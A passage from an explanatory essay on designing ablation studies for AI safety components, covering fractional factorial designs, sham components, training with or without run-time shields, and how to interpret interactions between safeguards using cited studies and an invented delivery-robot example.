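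The half fraction also loses direct leave-one-out comparisons, which matters particularly for ablation. No two of its stacks differ by only one component, since adding or removing one turns an odd number into an even one. It includes the full stack but not the bare agent, while the half with even numbers of components includes the bare agent but not the full stack. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers* describes a planned trial that uses a half fraction of this size and has no group with ordinary care only. The trial estimates the effect of one component by comparing conditions 1 to 8 with conditions 9 to 16. For an agent, the missing bare or full stack is worth adding, which brings the 160 training runs to 170.

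Running a smaller fraction of the possible combinations mixes up more effects. Watkins and Newbold's trial, IMPROVE-2, tests seven components of online therapy on 767 adults with depression, using 32 of the 128 possible combinations. The average effect of concreteness training (practice in thinking about upsetting events in specific detail) is aliased with two four-component interactions and one five-component interaction. Some two-component interactions are also aliased with each other. The interaction between relaxation and activity scheduling follows exactly the same pattern across the conditions as the one between absorption training and thought challenging, so the data alone can't separate the two. The researchers chose the fraction so that the pairs they cared about most avoided this problem.

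Watkins and Newbold judge that interactions among many factors are usually negligible, but say that this may not always hold. Safeguards are a likely exception, because developers often add them as backups for one another. For example, if any one of five safeguards is enough to prevent a certain accident, the accident might happen in every episode with the bare agent and never with any other stack. The half fraction containing stacks with an odd number of safeguards leaves out the bare agent and records no accidents, so every safeguard appears useless. In the even half, each safeguard appears to lower the accident rate by 12.5 percentage points. Both results are wrong, since the average reduction over all 32 stacks is 6.25 points.

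### Sham components

Removing some components also changes other things about the agent. Deleting written rules from a prompt makes the prompt shorter. Removing a model judge makes the agent faster, which could affect whether it finishes before a time limit. The measured effect then includes both the loss of the safety function and these side changes.

A sham component takes the real one's place but can't affect safety. A sham model judge could make the same call and wait for the answer, then approve every action. A sham version of the robot's shield could read E's estimate and let every action through. Comparing the real component with its sham isolates the effect of its decisions, and comparing the sham with no component shows the effect of the side changes.

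A sham component has to closely match the safeguard it replaces. Watkins and Newbold describe a meta-analysis of psychotherapy trials in which active treatments did much better than placebo treatments that differed in structure, such as the number of sessions or the therapist's training. The difference was negligible when the placebos had an equivalent structure. An ablation with a poorly matched sham could overstate a safeguard's benefit in the same way.

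Deleting part of a trained model's prompt can leave it with an input unlike those it was trained on. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that plays a user with personal facts to reveal. Labels in the prompt control when the model may reveal each fact, and every training example contained them. If an experimenter deletes the labels and the model gets worse, the cause may be the missing information or just the unfamiliar prompt.

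One answer is to retrain the model without the labels. Another is a placebo that keeps every label in place but shuffles the facts among them, which makes the information wrong without changing the prompt's length or layout. Two other, more obvious placebos failed. Exchanging the labels between simulated people left 66.3% of the facts with their correct condition, and exchanging only some labels within one person created impossible combinations for 64.8% of them.

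However, the shuffled version gives the model false information, which could do more damage than giving it none, so it isn't a neutral baseline. In a safety ablation, a prompt with the wrong rules could easily produce more violations than a prompt with no rules. Comparing the real rules with the wrong ones would then make the real rules look more effective than they are.

*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI*, an unreviewed manuscript posted on Zenodo, uses a factorial design that crosses the type of safety gate with the source of the temptations put to the agent and the state of a ledger. Adding a sham gate increased the number of conditions from 12 to 16.

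Across 11,700 trials, the gate was the dominant factor, with a partial eta squared of 0.924, meaning it accounted for about 92% of the variation not explained by the other factors. This figure covers all levels of the gate factor together, so it doesn't isolate the comparison between the real gate and the sham, which tests whether the gate's decisions matter. Human testers evaded the gate 51.3% of the time, so a dominant effect in one set of trials doesn't mean the gate is hard to evade.

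### Slots that cannot be empty

Some components have no sensible "off" setting, but the experimenter can still compare alternatives. Gwadz and colleagues do this for one of their five components, help with navigating the health system, by giving every participant either a short or a long version. The comparison estimates the benefit of the long version over the short one, but not the benefit of the help as a whole.

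An early ablation in AI safety research had two such slots. Researchers compared penalties for side effects in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. A side-effect penalty can't be computed without both a baseline (a state of the world to compare the present one with) and a deviation measure (a way to score the difference).

The baselines were the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, and a stepwise version in which it does nothing only at the latest step. One deviation measure, unreachability, covers only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. The other two are broader, covering which states it can still reach or how well it could still pursue other goals. The researchers combined baselines with deviation measures and looked at what each resulting penalty encouraged the agent to do.

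In one gridworld, where the agent should have left a conveyor belt alone, both broader measures made it interfere when the baseline was the starting state. Unreachability didn't, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and merely discouraged movement. In another gridworld, unreachability failed to stop the agent from pushing a box irretrievably into a corner, whichever baseline the researchers used. The broader measures prevented this.

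Testing each baseline with each deviation measure showed that the choice of baseline matters. Testing the three baselines only with unreachability might have missed this, because all three avoided interference in the first world and failed the same way every time in the second. The deviation measure could sometimes correct a harmful incentive from the baseline, but no baseline could correct the failure with the box. Two groups implemented the ablation separately and got similar results, apart from one baseline in one environment.

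### Components that come out only as a group

Removing one mechanism may also remove others that share its code. Marsden and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated the minds of their simulated inhabitants. Removing the admission gate, which decides which observations become lasting beliefs, also removed the limit on how much an inhabitant takes in and the control that responds to novelty.

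Over a simulated week, the average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and the average number of actions accepted under the settlement's rules fell from 16.7 to 5.7. Each version was run only three times, but the ranges for accepted actions were far apart (16 to 18 and 5 to 7). Marsden and colleagues claim only that the group of mechanisms matters and do not attribute the effect to any one of them. To separate their effects, they would need a switch for each mechanism and a new dependency graph showing which combinations of the three can work.

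Sohail and Haider could have tested their safety layers separately but mostly didn't. Three layers can each be switched on or off: one hides forbidden actions, one checks an action's details before it runs, and one holds certain workflows for human approval. The experiment used only two of the eight possible combinations, all on and all off. On 25 scenarios with one trial each, the agent completed 23 tasks with the layers and 17 without them. It changed the wrong client's records twice, both times without the layers.

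This is reasonable evidence for the three layers together, within the limits of single trials. It doesn't show which layer prevented the two wrong changes. Asking the user which client they meant might have prevented them, and so might a human check before the action. Sohail and Haider say they confirmed the hypothesis that disabling a layer increases the failures it targets without affecting the others, but they never disabled one layer by itself, so their experiment can't confirm this. They leave those runs to future work, although the six missing combinations would take only 150 more trials and no training.

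The experimenters couldn't disable a fourth layer, which keeps each user's actions inside the right workspace, without changing how the company's software stores data. All three measured attempts to cross between workspaces failed in both conditions. The layer evidently worked, but because it was on throughout, the equal scores don't measure its contribution. To measure that, an experimenter would have to build a copy of the software without the layer and fill it with invented data.

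The list of actions available to the model also stayed in place in both conditions, because the model can't do anything without it. The list is therefore another slot, and comparing it with a longer or shorter list would be more informative than removing it.

### Letting early results choose the next ablation

When there are too many components for any fixed design, the experimenter can use the results so far to choose what to run next. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for software that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes. It first reproduces a published model's results, then proposes ablations and runs them.

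It also uses a dependency graph, but one that links steps of the work instead of components. The system has to propose an ablation before running it, and run it before interpreting and ranking the result, while independent steps can run in parallel. This graph wouldn't stop anyone from testing an infeasible subset of components, so an agent's developers would still need a graph of how the components depend on one another.

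To choose the next ablation, the system uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options whose value is unknown. Each option a is a family of related ablations. After trying every family once, the system picks the one with the highest value of

μₐ + β√(ln(T + 1) / nₐ)

where μₐ is the average reward from the family so far, nₐ is the number of times the system has tried it, and T is the total number of trials. The first term favours families that have had large effects. The second favours neglected ones, and β, which shrinks as the study goes on, sets how much that counts. The reward is the absolute size of the change in the model's score, minus a charge for computing time, so a component that harms the model attracts as much attention as one that helps it equally.

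Experts picked the five most important components in each of three biology models, and the system identified 14 of those 15 (93.3%). When Xia and colleagues replaced the bandit with random choice, it identified 8 (53.3%). The system also makes each change in a separate copy of the code so that one ablation can't affect another. Without separate copies, accuracy stayed the same but the average time rose from 45.2 to 78.5 minutes.

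This way of choosing can overlook backup safeguards. Removing only a backup has little or no effect, so the algorithm would soon turn to other components and might never test removing both the backup and the main safeguard. A developer can reduce this risk by first running a fixed set of stacks, such as the bare agent, the full stack and every feasible removal of one component, and by reserving part of the remaining budget for removing pairs of components suspected of backing each other up.

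## Should a component be removed before training or after it?

Engineers can remove a shield that runs during training either before training starts or after it ends. Training new agents without the shield shows whether it was worth having, while switching it off in a trained agent shows whether that agent has come to rely on it. The two experiments can give very different numbers, so anyone who reports a "no shield" result needs to state which experiment produced it.

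### Four scores instead of two

Crossing the two choices gives four scores, labelled A to D here:

| | Tested without the shield | Tested with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the shield** | A | B |
| **Trained with the shield** | C | D |

Each pair of cells has its own meaning:

- D − A is the effect of having the shield throughout, compared with never having it.
- D − C is what a shield-trained agent loses when someone switches the shield off.
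- B − A is what the shield adds to an agent that trained without it.
- D − B is the benefit of training with the shield, provided it stays on in use.
- C − A is what training with the shield leaves behind in the policy once the shield is gone.

D − A is the sum of C − A, the effect of training with the shield, and D − C, the effect of keeping it on afterward. A developer who measures only D − A can't tell whether the shield produced a better policy or kept correcting a bad one. A developer who will always keep the shield on should compare B and D. One who wants to remove it after training because it is slow or expensive should compare A and C, and C also shows what happens if the shield fails. If developers don't train the language model in their agent, only A and B exist.

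A weak policy benefits from a shield whether or not it trained with one, so a large D − C doesn't prove that the agent learned to rely on the shield. The part of D − C that comes from training is (D − C) − (B − A), which subtracts the shield's benefit to an agent that trained without one. Measuring B takes no extra training.

### The run-time assurance ablation

The earlier reference study on this question, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), covers all four combinations of training and testing with and without run-time assurance, which here means a shield. It trained 880 agents, ten seeds in each of 88 set-ups, and tested each trained agent 100 times, with the shield on and with it off.

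They used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from actions that its current policy chose, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from a store of older experience. The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

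The researchers compared five ways of training, in order of complexity, and described each as building on the ones before. But they dropped the plain penalty when they added the shield, so the sequence isn't quite a stack. The table gives the share of trials in which PPO agents docked in two dimensions. The shield used here hands control to a backup controller at the last safe moment.

| Training | Tested with the shield | Tested without it |
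|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield, no penalty | 92.0% | 34.1% |
| Shield, penalty when it intervenes | 73.1% | 46.0% |
| Shield, its corrected action stored as the agent's own | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Agents trained with an unpenalised shield docked in 92% of trials with it and 34% without it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly when the shield is off. These agents clearly meet that definition, but so do the agents in the top row, which never trained with a shield. Their docking rate fell by 46.8 points when the shield was off, compared with 57.9 for the shield-trained agents, so only about 11 points of the loss are specific to training with the shield.

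Success rates are also a poor measure of dependence here, because a docking counts as a success even if the spacecraft was speeding on the way. When both groups flew with the shield off, the agents in the top row averaged 144 violations per episode over an average of 321 steps, so they were in violation for about 45% of the flight. The agents trained with the unpenalised shield docked slightly more often, but they averaged 148 violations over 176 steps, or about 84% of the flight.

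For another kind of shield, which checks the state against a safe region defined in advance, success rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Agents trained with this shield but no penalty docked in 85% of trials when they kept the shield and 83% when it was removed, but without it they committed an average of 155 violations in 230 steps.

Penalising interventions often made agents less dependent on the shield. In three-dimensional docking, agents penalised for triggering the backup-controller shield succeeded in 89% of trials with it and 92% without it, though they averaged about one violation per episode when it was off. In two dimensions, the same shield and penalty gave success rates of 73% with the shield and 46% without it, so a penalty doesn't rule out dependence. On the pendulum, PPO agents balanced equally well with and without the shield in every configuration tested except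 the one with corrected actions. An ablation on an easy task like this could miss a dependence that would appear on a harder one.

### Why dependence forms, and why only in some agents

Suppose the invented robot proposes to drive at full speed towards a person and the shield, H, brakes instead. The result comes from braking, but the learning algorithm may credit it to the proposal to drive at full speed. Without a penalty for the unsafe proposal, the reward doesn't train the policy to propose braking itself.

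*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies this problem in teams of robots that have to avoid colliding. A shield turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so SAC can overestimate the value of unsafe proposals. The shield also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of recovering from them. Robots trained using SAC with the shield collided in 98% of episodes when the shield was removed after training.

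Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with the same configuration differed, and they attribute this to the random seed. A plausible reason is that when a shield corrects unsafe actions without penalising the agent, safe and unsafe proposals earn the same reward, so the random actions an agent tries early in training can determine which kind it learns to propose.

Their evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks, though. They point to the large standard deviations in the dependent groups. But each trial is either a success or a failure, so the standard deviation of success follows from the average:

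√(0.341 × 0.659) ≈ 0.47

They report this figure for the unpenalised shield in two dimensions. It could come from ten agents that each dock a third of the time, or from three or four that dock reliably and six or seven that almost never dock. The standard deviation of the return, which also rose, has a similar weakness because it mixes variation between agents with variation between episodes of the same agent. Reporting each agent's success rate would show which explanation is correct.

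The seed affects the averages. Agents trained and tested without a shield should score about the same whichever shield the rest of the experiment used. But in two-dimensional docking, the success rate of these PPO agents ranged from 20% to 47% without a penalty, and from 68% to 93% with the plain penalty, across the experiments on four kinds of shield. The 11 points specific to training with the shield could easily be due to chance, even though each average covers ten agents.

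### Why the 2022 study preferred a plain penalty

Hamilton and colleagues rank configurations by how well the agents perform without the shield, and break ties by how quickly the agents learn. By this ranking, the plain penalty for violations was consistently among the best. They recommend the penalised shield only where exploration has to be safe, for example when a real robot could damage itself or hurt someone while learning. They conclude that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration.

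This follows from their criterion, and a developer who intends to keep the shield might reasonably choose differently. Two of the four shields make the smallest change that keeps an action safe, instead of handing over to a backup controller. In two-dimensional docking with these shields on, PPO agents trained with them and without a penalty succeeded in about 96% of trials, compared with 68% and 78% for agents trained with the plain penalty. However, the shield intervened in nearly 90% of the shield-trained agents' steps, so a developer who keeps it would be relying heavily on one component.

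The penalties weren't equal either. The docking reward deducts 0.001 for each step on which the shield intervenes and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Some of the plain penalty's advantage may therefore come from its size, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

The evidence also comes mostly from PPO. SAC agents rarely docked in any configuration, with or without the shield, so their success rates are weak evidence about dependence on the shield. The researchers attribute the rare docking partly to reward values that the environments' designers chose with PPO in mind.

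### Later work on keeping the shield or dropping it

Several later studies treat dependence as harmless because the shield stays on after training. They focus on D and compare it with B. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) notes that a policy trained without a shield may repeatedly choose actions that would break a constraint. The shield's repeated corrections then produce jerky, inefficient motion known as chattering. In the paper's small-drone experiment, a PPO controller trained with the shield flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed its path poorly once the shield was on.

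Their reward during training was

reward − α × (size of the correction)²

where α sets the weight of the penalty. A fixed charge for every intervention treats a tiny correction and a drastic one alike, and the squared version worked best in their experiments. It also reduces dependence, since an agent that proposes safe actions pays nothing.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives a theoretical reason to train with the shield. If the shield prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, an agent trained with it converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof concerns long-run performance with the shield on, so it gives no assurance about C.

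*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same shield in training and in deployment so that robots learn strategies that avoid needless overrides. An ablation in *FAITH* (2026) supports this approach. Policies that trained without the shield and used it only afterwards earned a lower return than policies trained with it, because they hadn't adapted to the shield. They were also slightly less safe, but this difference is harder to interpret because the two groups may have had different shields. The shield in *FAITH* is itself learned, and the paper suggests that the unsafe actions of an unadapted policy fill the training data and make a good shield harder to learn.

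Gadipudi and colleagues want to drop the shield instead. The shield has to solve one joint problem for the whole team, which takes 16.9 milliseconds with 20 robots, while each robot can run its own policy in 0.6 milliseconds. They train the policy only on actions that the robots carried out, and also have it imitate the shield's answers in artificial near-collision states. These states exist only as inputs to the shield, so no robot has to come close to a crash.

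When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the shield. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Policies from an earlier method, which trains with the shield and adjusts the reward, collided in up to 44% of episodes with local sensing and up to 67% when they observed the whole scene. Each figure comes from three seeds.

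They also prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take a robot past its safety margin. Let h be the distance left before the robot crosses that margin. The shield lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is here a constant of the shield. If the unshielded policy never exceeds that rate by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robot runs. Small errors therefore don't build up into a collision. This result holds for robots that set their velocity directly and start within the margin.

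Training on the executed actions resembles the configuration that failed in the 2022 study, where PPO agents trained on corrected actions almost never docked. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a likely reason for the different results. An algorithm like PPO has to learn from the actions its own policy proposed, but an algorithm that can use other policies' data can learn from the shield's corrections as it would from an expert's actions.

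### A shield removed from a controller that decides when to act

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) ablates the shield of a controller that chooses both an action and how long to hold it before deciding again. Holding an action for longer reduces sensing, computation and communication. The shield predicts the state at the next decision and, if the predicted tilt is too large, substitutes a standard backup action, held for the shortest interval.

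The researchers removed the shield's override together with the penalty for triggering it, and trained again with three seeds per task. The average interval fell by a factor of between 1.27 and 1.84:

| Task | With shield and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole (a pole balanced on a cart) | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

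The controllers without the shield also strayed further from their target position. On the quadrotor, the measure of horizontal deviation rose from 2.33 to 6.99.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield both improves what the controller learns and protects it in use. The experiment measures D − A, which combines the two effects. The shield overrode fewer than 2% of the finished controllers' decisions, and only 0.04% on cart-pole, so most of the benefit probably arose in training. But a single override can prevent a fall, so finding out how much those few mattered would require testing the finished controllers with the shield off.

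The effects of the override and the penalty are also hard to separate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the override with a penalty whose weight adapts during training. The intervals were 0.304 seconds on the pendulum, 0.149 on cart-pole and 0.188 on the quadrotor, which is worse than with neither component on two of the three tasks. The override therefore seems to be the useful part, but no reported run used it without the penalty.

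On a harder task, a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, the interval rose slightly when the shield was removed, from 0.302 to 0.310 seconds, and the measure of sideways tilt roughly doubled. This result comes from one seed and a different learning algorithm, so it is more a reason for caution about the general claim than evidence against it.

### Settings tuned only for the full stack

An ablation with retraining is fair only if the agent with the smaller stack gets a proper chance to learn. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published comparisons from the original code and found that some researchers had tuned the settings of their safe method but left the ordinary one at its defaults. In other comparisons, the two methods had different starting conditions, or the ordinary agent had to learn to continue after a crash that should have ended the episode. Once Hamilton and colleagues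 corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They describe these replications only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how widespread the problem is.

Using the same settings for every variant doesn't necessarily solve this. In Haroon and colleagues' controller, a weight in the reward sets how much long intervals count. They tried 11 weights with the full controller, then reported the ablation at weights where the full controller did best or nearly best. On cart-pole, changing this weight alone varied the full controller's best interval from 0.130 to 0.308 seconds, a larger difference than the shield made. A controller without the shield might well have done better at a different weight.

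The invented robot could have the same problem. Its developers might choose a small penalty weight λ because H blocks whatever the penalty fails to discourage. If they then remove H and retrain with the same λ, the robot may have many collisions that a larger λ would have prevented.

The remedy is to retune each variant with the same budget, for example 20 settings each, and to choose each variant's best settings on training runs and episodes that are not used in the final comparison. Reporting the result with the old settings is also useful, because it estimates what happens if somebody deletes the component and retrains without changing anything else. The retuned result shows whether the agent needs the component at all.

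Researchers should use the same rule to choose a checkpoint (a version of the agent saved during training) for every variant. Haroon and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each run. By the end of training, the full cart-pole controller's interval had fallen from 0.308 to 0.150 seconds, so comparing final versions could have given quite different results.

### Starting states that only one agent gets

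Some shields also affect where episodes begin. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' method, the program draws random starting states until it finds one from which the shield can keep the drone safe. This avoids wasting training time on hopeless episodes, but an agent without the shield may still have to start from the rejected states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision is unavoidable from 20% of the possible starting states, and that two robots each succeed in 90% of episodes that start from the other 80%. If the robot with the shield starts only from those recoverable states, it scores 90%. If the robot without the shield starts from all the states, it scores 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The shield then appears to add 18 percentage points, even though the two robots perform equally well from the same states.

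Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treat safe starts as a separate modification from filtering the actions, and an ablation should do the same. Before the experiment, the experimenter can use the shield's check to draw up two lists of starting states, one for training and one for testing, and give the same lists to every agent, including those without a shield. To measure the effect of the safe starts, the experimenter can switch them on and off separately in training while keeping the test list fixed.

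## What does it mean when effects do not add up?

Suppose one safety component lowers an agent's success rate by 6 percentage points when used alone, and another lowers it by 20 when used alone. With both on, the rate might fall by 26 points or by only 9. If it falls by 9, each component's effect depends on whether the other is on, so adding their separate effects gives the wrong total.

### The interaction of two components

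The interaction of components i and j is

v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither)

where v is, as before, the average score with exactly those components on. The same formula is easier to read with its terms grouped:

[v(both) − v(i only)] − [v(j only) − v(neither)]

The interaction between components i and j is the effect of adding j to an agent that has i, minus the effect of adding j to an agent that lacks i. Swapping i and j gives the same number, so the interaction is a property of the pair. If it is zero, each component has the same effect with or without the other.

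The rest of the stack has to stay the same for all four scores, because a third component can change how two others interact. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) ablates three parts of a recommendation system and calculates the interaction between two of them twice, once with the third part on and once with it off.

In the invented delivery robot, the penalty P and the shield H both need the hazard estimator E, so every version of the robot includes E, and "neither" means the robot with E alone. Suppose the developers train robots with and without P, and add H only after training. The numbers below are also invented. They represent exact averages, so the example ignores how many training runs it would take to estimate them.

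| Components on | Successes per 100 episodes | Episodes with a violation, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 40 |
| E and P | 74 | 15 |
| E and H | 60 | 8 |
| E, P and H | 71 | 6 |

By itself, P costs 6 successes and H costs 20. If these effects added up, the full stack would succeed in 54 episodes. It succeeds in 71, so the interaction is

71 − 74 − 60 + 80 = +17

H reduces the number of successes by 20 when the developers add it before P, but by only 3 when they add it after P. P reduces the number of successes by 6 without H, but increases it by 11 with H.

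A likely explanation is that a policy trained with P rarely enters the states where H fires. Without P, the robot learns to pass close to people, so H keeps braking and the robot often runs out of time. With P, it learns to take detours around people, which means slightly fewer deliveries but much less braking. This also explains why P's effect changes direction, since the detours only reduce deliveries when H is absent but increase them when H would otherwise keep stopping the robot.

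The developers could test this explanation by counting H's overrides per episode in robots trained with and without P. If the counts were about the same, the explanation would be wrong, and they might check instead whether each override wastes less time in a robot that already moves cautiously.

A combination with a positive interaction can still reduce performance. The robot with P and H completes 9 fewer deliveries than the robot with neither. The +17 means only that this loss is smaller than adding the separate effects would predict.

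### Differences, ratios and other scales

The invented robot's violations show a different problem. P prevents 25 of the 40 violations and H prevents 32. That adds up to 57, more than there were to prevent. Together they prevent 34, and the interaction is

6 − 15 − 8 + 40 = +23

This score counts violations, so the positive sign means there are more violations than the separate effects predict. But that prediction was −17 violations, which is impossible. Any two components that each prevent more than half of the violations must interact on this scale, even if they work independently.

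Ratios avoid this. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction of two treatments both ways. On the additive scale it uses the formula above. On the multiplicative scale it uses

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

where p₁₁ is the rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. A value of 1 means no interaction. For the robot, P leaves 15/40 of the violations and H leaves 8/40. If the ratios multiplied, the two together would leave

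40 × 15/40 × 8/40 = 3 violations

In fact 6 remain, so the multiplicative interaction is 2. The same paper has a third scale that uses odds instead of rates, and on that scale the interaction is about 2.8.

Without P, H stops 80% of the violations (from 40 to 8), but with P it stops only 60% of the remaining violations (from 15 to 6). One possible reason is that both components rely on E. If E underestimates a hazard, P doesn't teach the robot to avoid it and H doesn't block it. A larger share of the violations that remain after adding P would then be ones that H can't catch.

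An experimenter can't escape the issue by finding that effects add up on one scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the size of one factor's effect must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. The algebra is short. No additive interaction means p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀. Substituting this into the condition for no multiplicative interaction gives

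(p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0

so one of the two factors has no effect by itself. A claim that two working safeguards "don't interact" is therefore incomplete until it names a scale.

Some interactions depend entirely on the scale. A paper on measurement in psychology, *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, explains that stretching or compressing the scale, without changing the order of the scores, can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph of the results don't cross. For example, if we rescore the robot's 6, 8, 15 and 40 violations as 0, 1, 2 and 3, P lowers the score by 1 with or without H, H lowers it by 2 with or without P, and the interaction is gone. But nobody who walks across that floor would accept the new scale, because it counts a drop from 40 violations to 15 as no better than a drop from 8 to 6.

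Rescoring can't remove the interaction in the success figures. P lowers success from 80 to 74 without H and raises it from 60 to 71 with H, and these directions stay the same on every scale that keeps the scores in order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes the same pattern in genetics, where a gene may increase a trait in one environment and decrease it in another. An effect that changes direction is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than one that only changes size, if there are enough runs to be confident of both directions.

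For violations, differences are usually more relevant than ratios, because each violation prevented is an accident avoided. Ratios are better for checking whether two safeguards fail independently. Readers can calculate either if an ablation reports all four scores.

### Comparing single removals with the total

Many papers report scores only for the full stack, the full stack with each component removed in turn, and the bare agent, so they don't give all four scores for any pair of components. Readers can still check roughly for interactions by comparing the sum of the leave-one-out effects with the total effect, v(full stack) − v(bare agent).

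With two components, the sum minus the total is exactly the interaction. For the invented robot's success rate, removing P from the full stack costs 11 successes and removing H gains 3, so the leave-one-out effects are +11 and −3. Their sum is +8 and the total effect is −9, so the difference is +17. (The total here is relative to the robot with E alone.)

If the losses from removing each component alone add up to more than the components' combined effect, this suggests that they need each other. For example, if two components add 10 points together and nothing separately, removing either one loses all 10, so the losses add up to 20. A sum smaller than the combined effect suggests that the components overlap. If either component is enough to gain the 10 points, removing only one loses nothing, so the losses add up to 0 even though the combined effect is still 10.

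In the robot example, whether P and H overlap or reinforce each other depends on the measure. For violations prevented, the leave-one-out effects are 2 for P and 9 for H, which sum to 11 against a total of 34. P and H therefore overlap in preventing violations, which may be what the developers want from a backup. For deliveries, they do better together than their separate effects suggest.

The check is less informative with more than two components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup mechanisms inside language models, uses a standard decomposition in which the loss from removing a set of parts equals the sum of the losses from removing each part alone, plus a term for each pair in the set, each group of three, and so on. The check gives only the sum of the terms for pairs and larger groups, in which positive terms can cancel negative ones.

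For example, suppose a stack has four components. A and B add 10 points together but nothing alone. C and D do the same job, and either one or both add 10 points. The full stack therefore scores 20 points more than the bare agent. Removing either A or B lowers the score by 10 points, and removing either C or D changes nothing, so the four leave-one-out effects also sum to 20. The check shows no discrepancy, even though no component acts independently.

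### A sum nearly three times the total

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, train a small language model to solve mathematics problems with guidance from a larger one. Their method adds a number of parts to a simpler training procedure, DRIFT. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the full method answered 69.8% correctly. Jha and Kumar then removed nine parts one at a time, with five seeds for each variant:

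| Part removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Partial credit for nearly correct answers | 3.5 |
| Warm-up on the larger model's solutions | 3.2 |
| Extra weight on words where the larger model is uncertain | 2.9 |
| Schedule that adapts to the small model's progress | 2.2 |
| Final round of training on its own consistent, correct answers | 2.0 |
| Baseline that reduces random variation in the updates | 1.9 |
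| Matching of the two models' uncertainty | 1.4 |
| Preference for short correct answers | 0.8 |
| Limit on straying from the larger model | 0.6 |

These losses sum to 18.5 points. DRIFT alone scored 63.1%, so removing everything the method adds cost only 6.7 points.

Jha and Kumar take the difference as a sign of positive interactions, which they summarize as "the whole is greater than the sum of removals". The phrase has the comparison backwards, since the whole is 6.7 and the sum of removals is 18.5, but the figures do fit their claim about positive interactions. Removing partial credit lowers the score by 3.5 points, and going from there down to DRIFT lowers it by only another 3.2. The remaining parts evidently contribute much less without partial credit than they seem to in the full method.

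They also call this a strength, which is debatable because losing any one of the three most important parts removes 43% to 52% of the method's gain over DRIFT. In a stack of safety components, the same pattern would mean that a single fault could undo about half of the protection.

The two sides of the comparison may not cover the same parts. Jha and Kumar describe the baseline that reduces random variation as part of DRIFT, so the DRIFT-only variant may still include it. Excluding the baseline's effect lowers the sum to 16.6, which is still about two and a half times the total. Also, the test that removes only partial credit keeps the reward for fully correct answers, which the DRIFT-only variant lacks. Removing the whole reward would probably have caused a larger drop and widened the gap.

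The 11.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The full method's score appears nine times in the sum and once in the total, so any error in it is multiplied by eight in the gap. Even so, the standard deviations that Jha and Kumar report imply a standard error of about 2 points for the gap, if the runs were independent. The check can't identify which parts depend on each other. Nine parts form 36 pairs, and finding the important ones would require testing variants with two parts removed.

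*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports the opposite result. The study adds four parts to a network that labels land use in overhead images. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. Removing the parts one at a time lowered the score by 0.0133, 0.0073, 0.0060 and 0.0018, a total of 0.0284, but the full model scored 0.0925 higher than the network with none of them. The study attributes this to overlap between the parts, which lets the others compensate when one is missing.

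That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Each model was trained only once, and the study treats differences below 0.005 as unreliable, a threshold that the smallest of the four effects doesn't reach. The study also has no run of the full model with all four parts switched off. It uses the plain network for comparison instead, which may differ from the full model in some way that none of the four switches controls. If the full model with all four parts off scored about 0.53, the four effects would add up, and the rest of the gain over the plain network would have come from something else. The study lists this run as the most useful one still to do.

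### Dividing the total among the components

A developer may still want a single number for each component, with the numbers adding up to the total. A stacking sequence provides such numbers, but they depend on the order in which the components are added. For the invented robot, the total change in success is −9. If the developers add E, then P, then H, the changes are 0 for E, −6 for P and −3 for H. If they add E, then H, then P, the changes are 0 for E, −20 for H and +11 for P.

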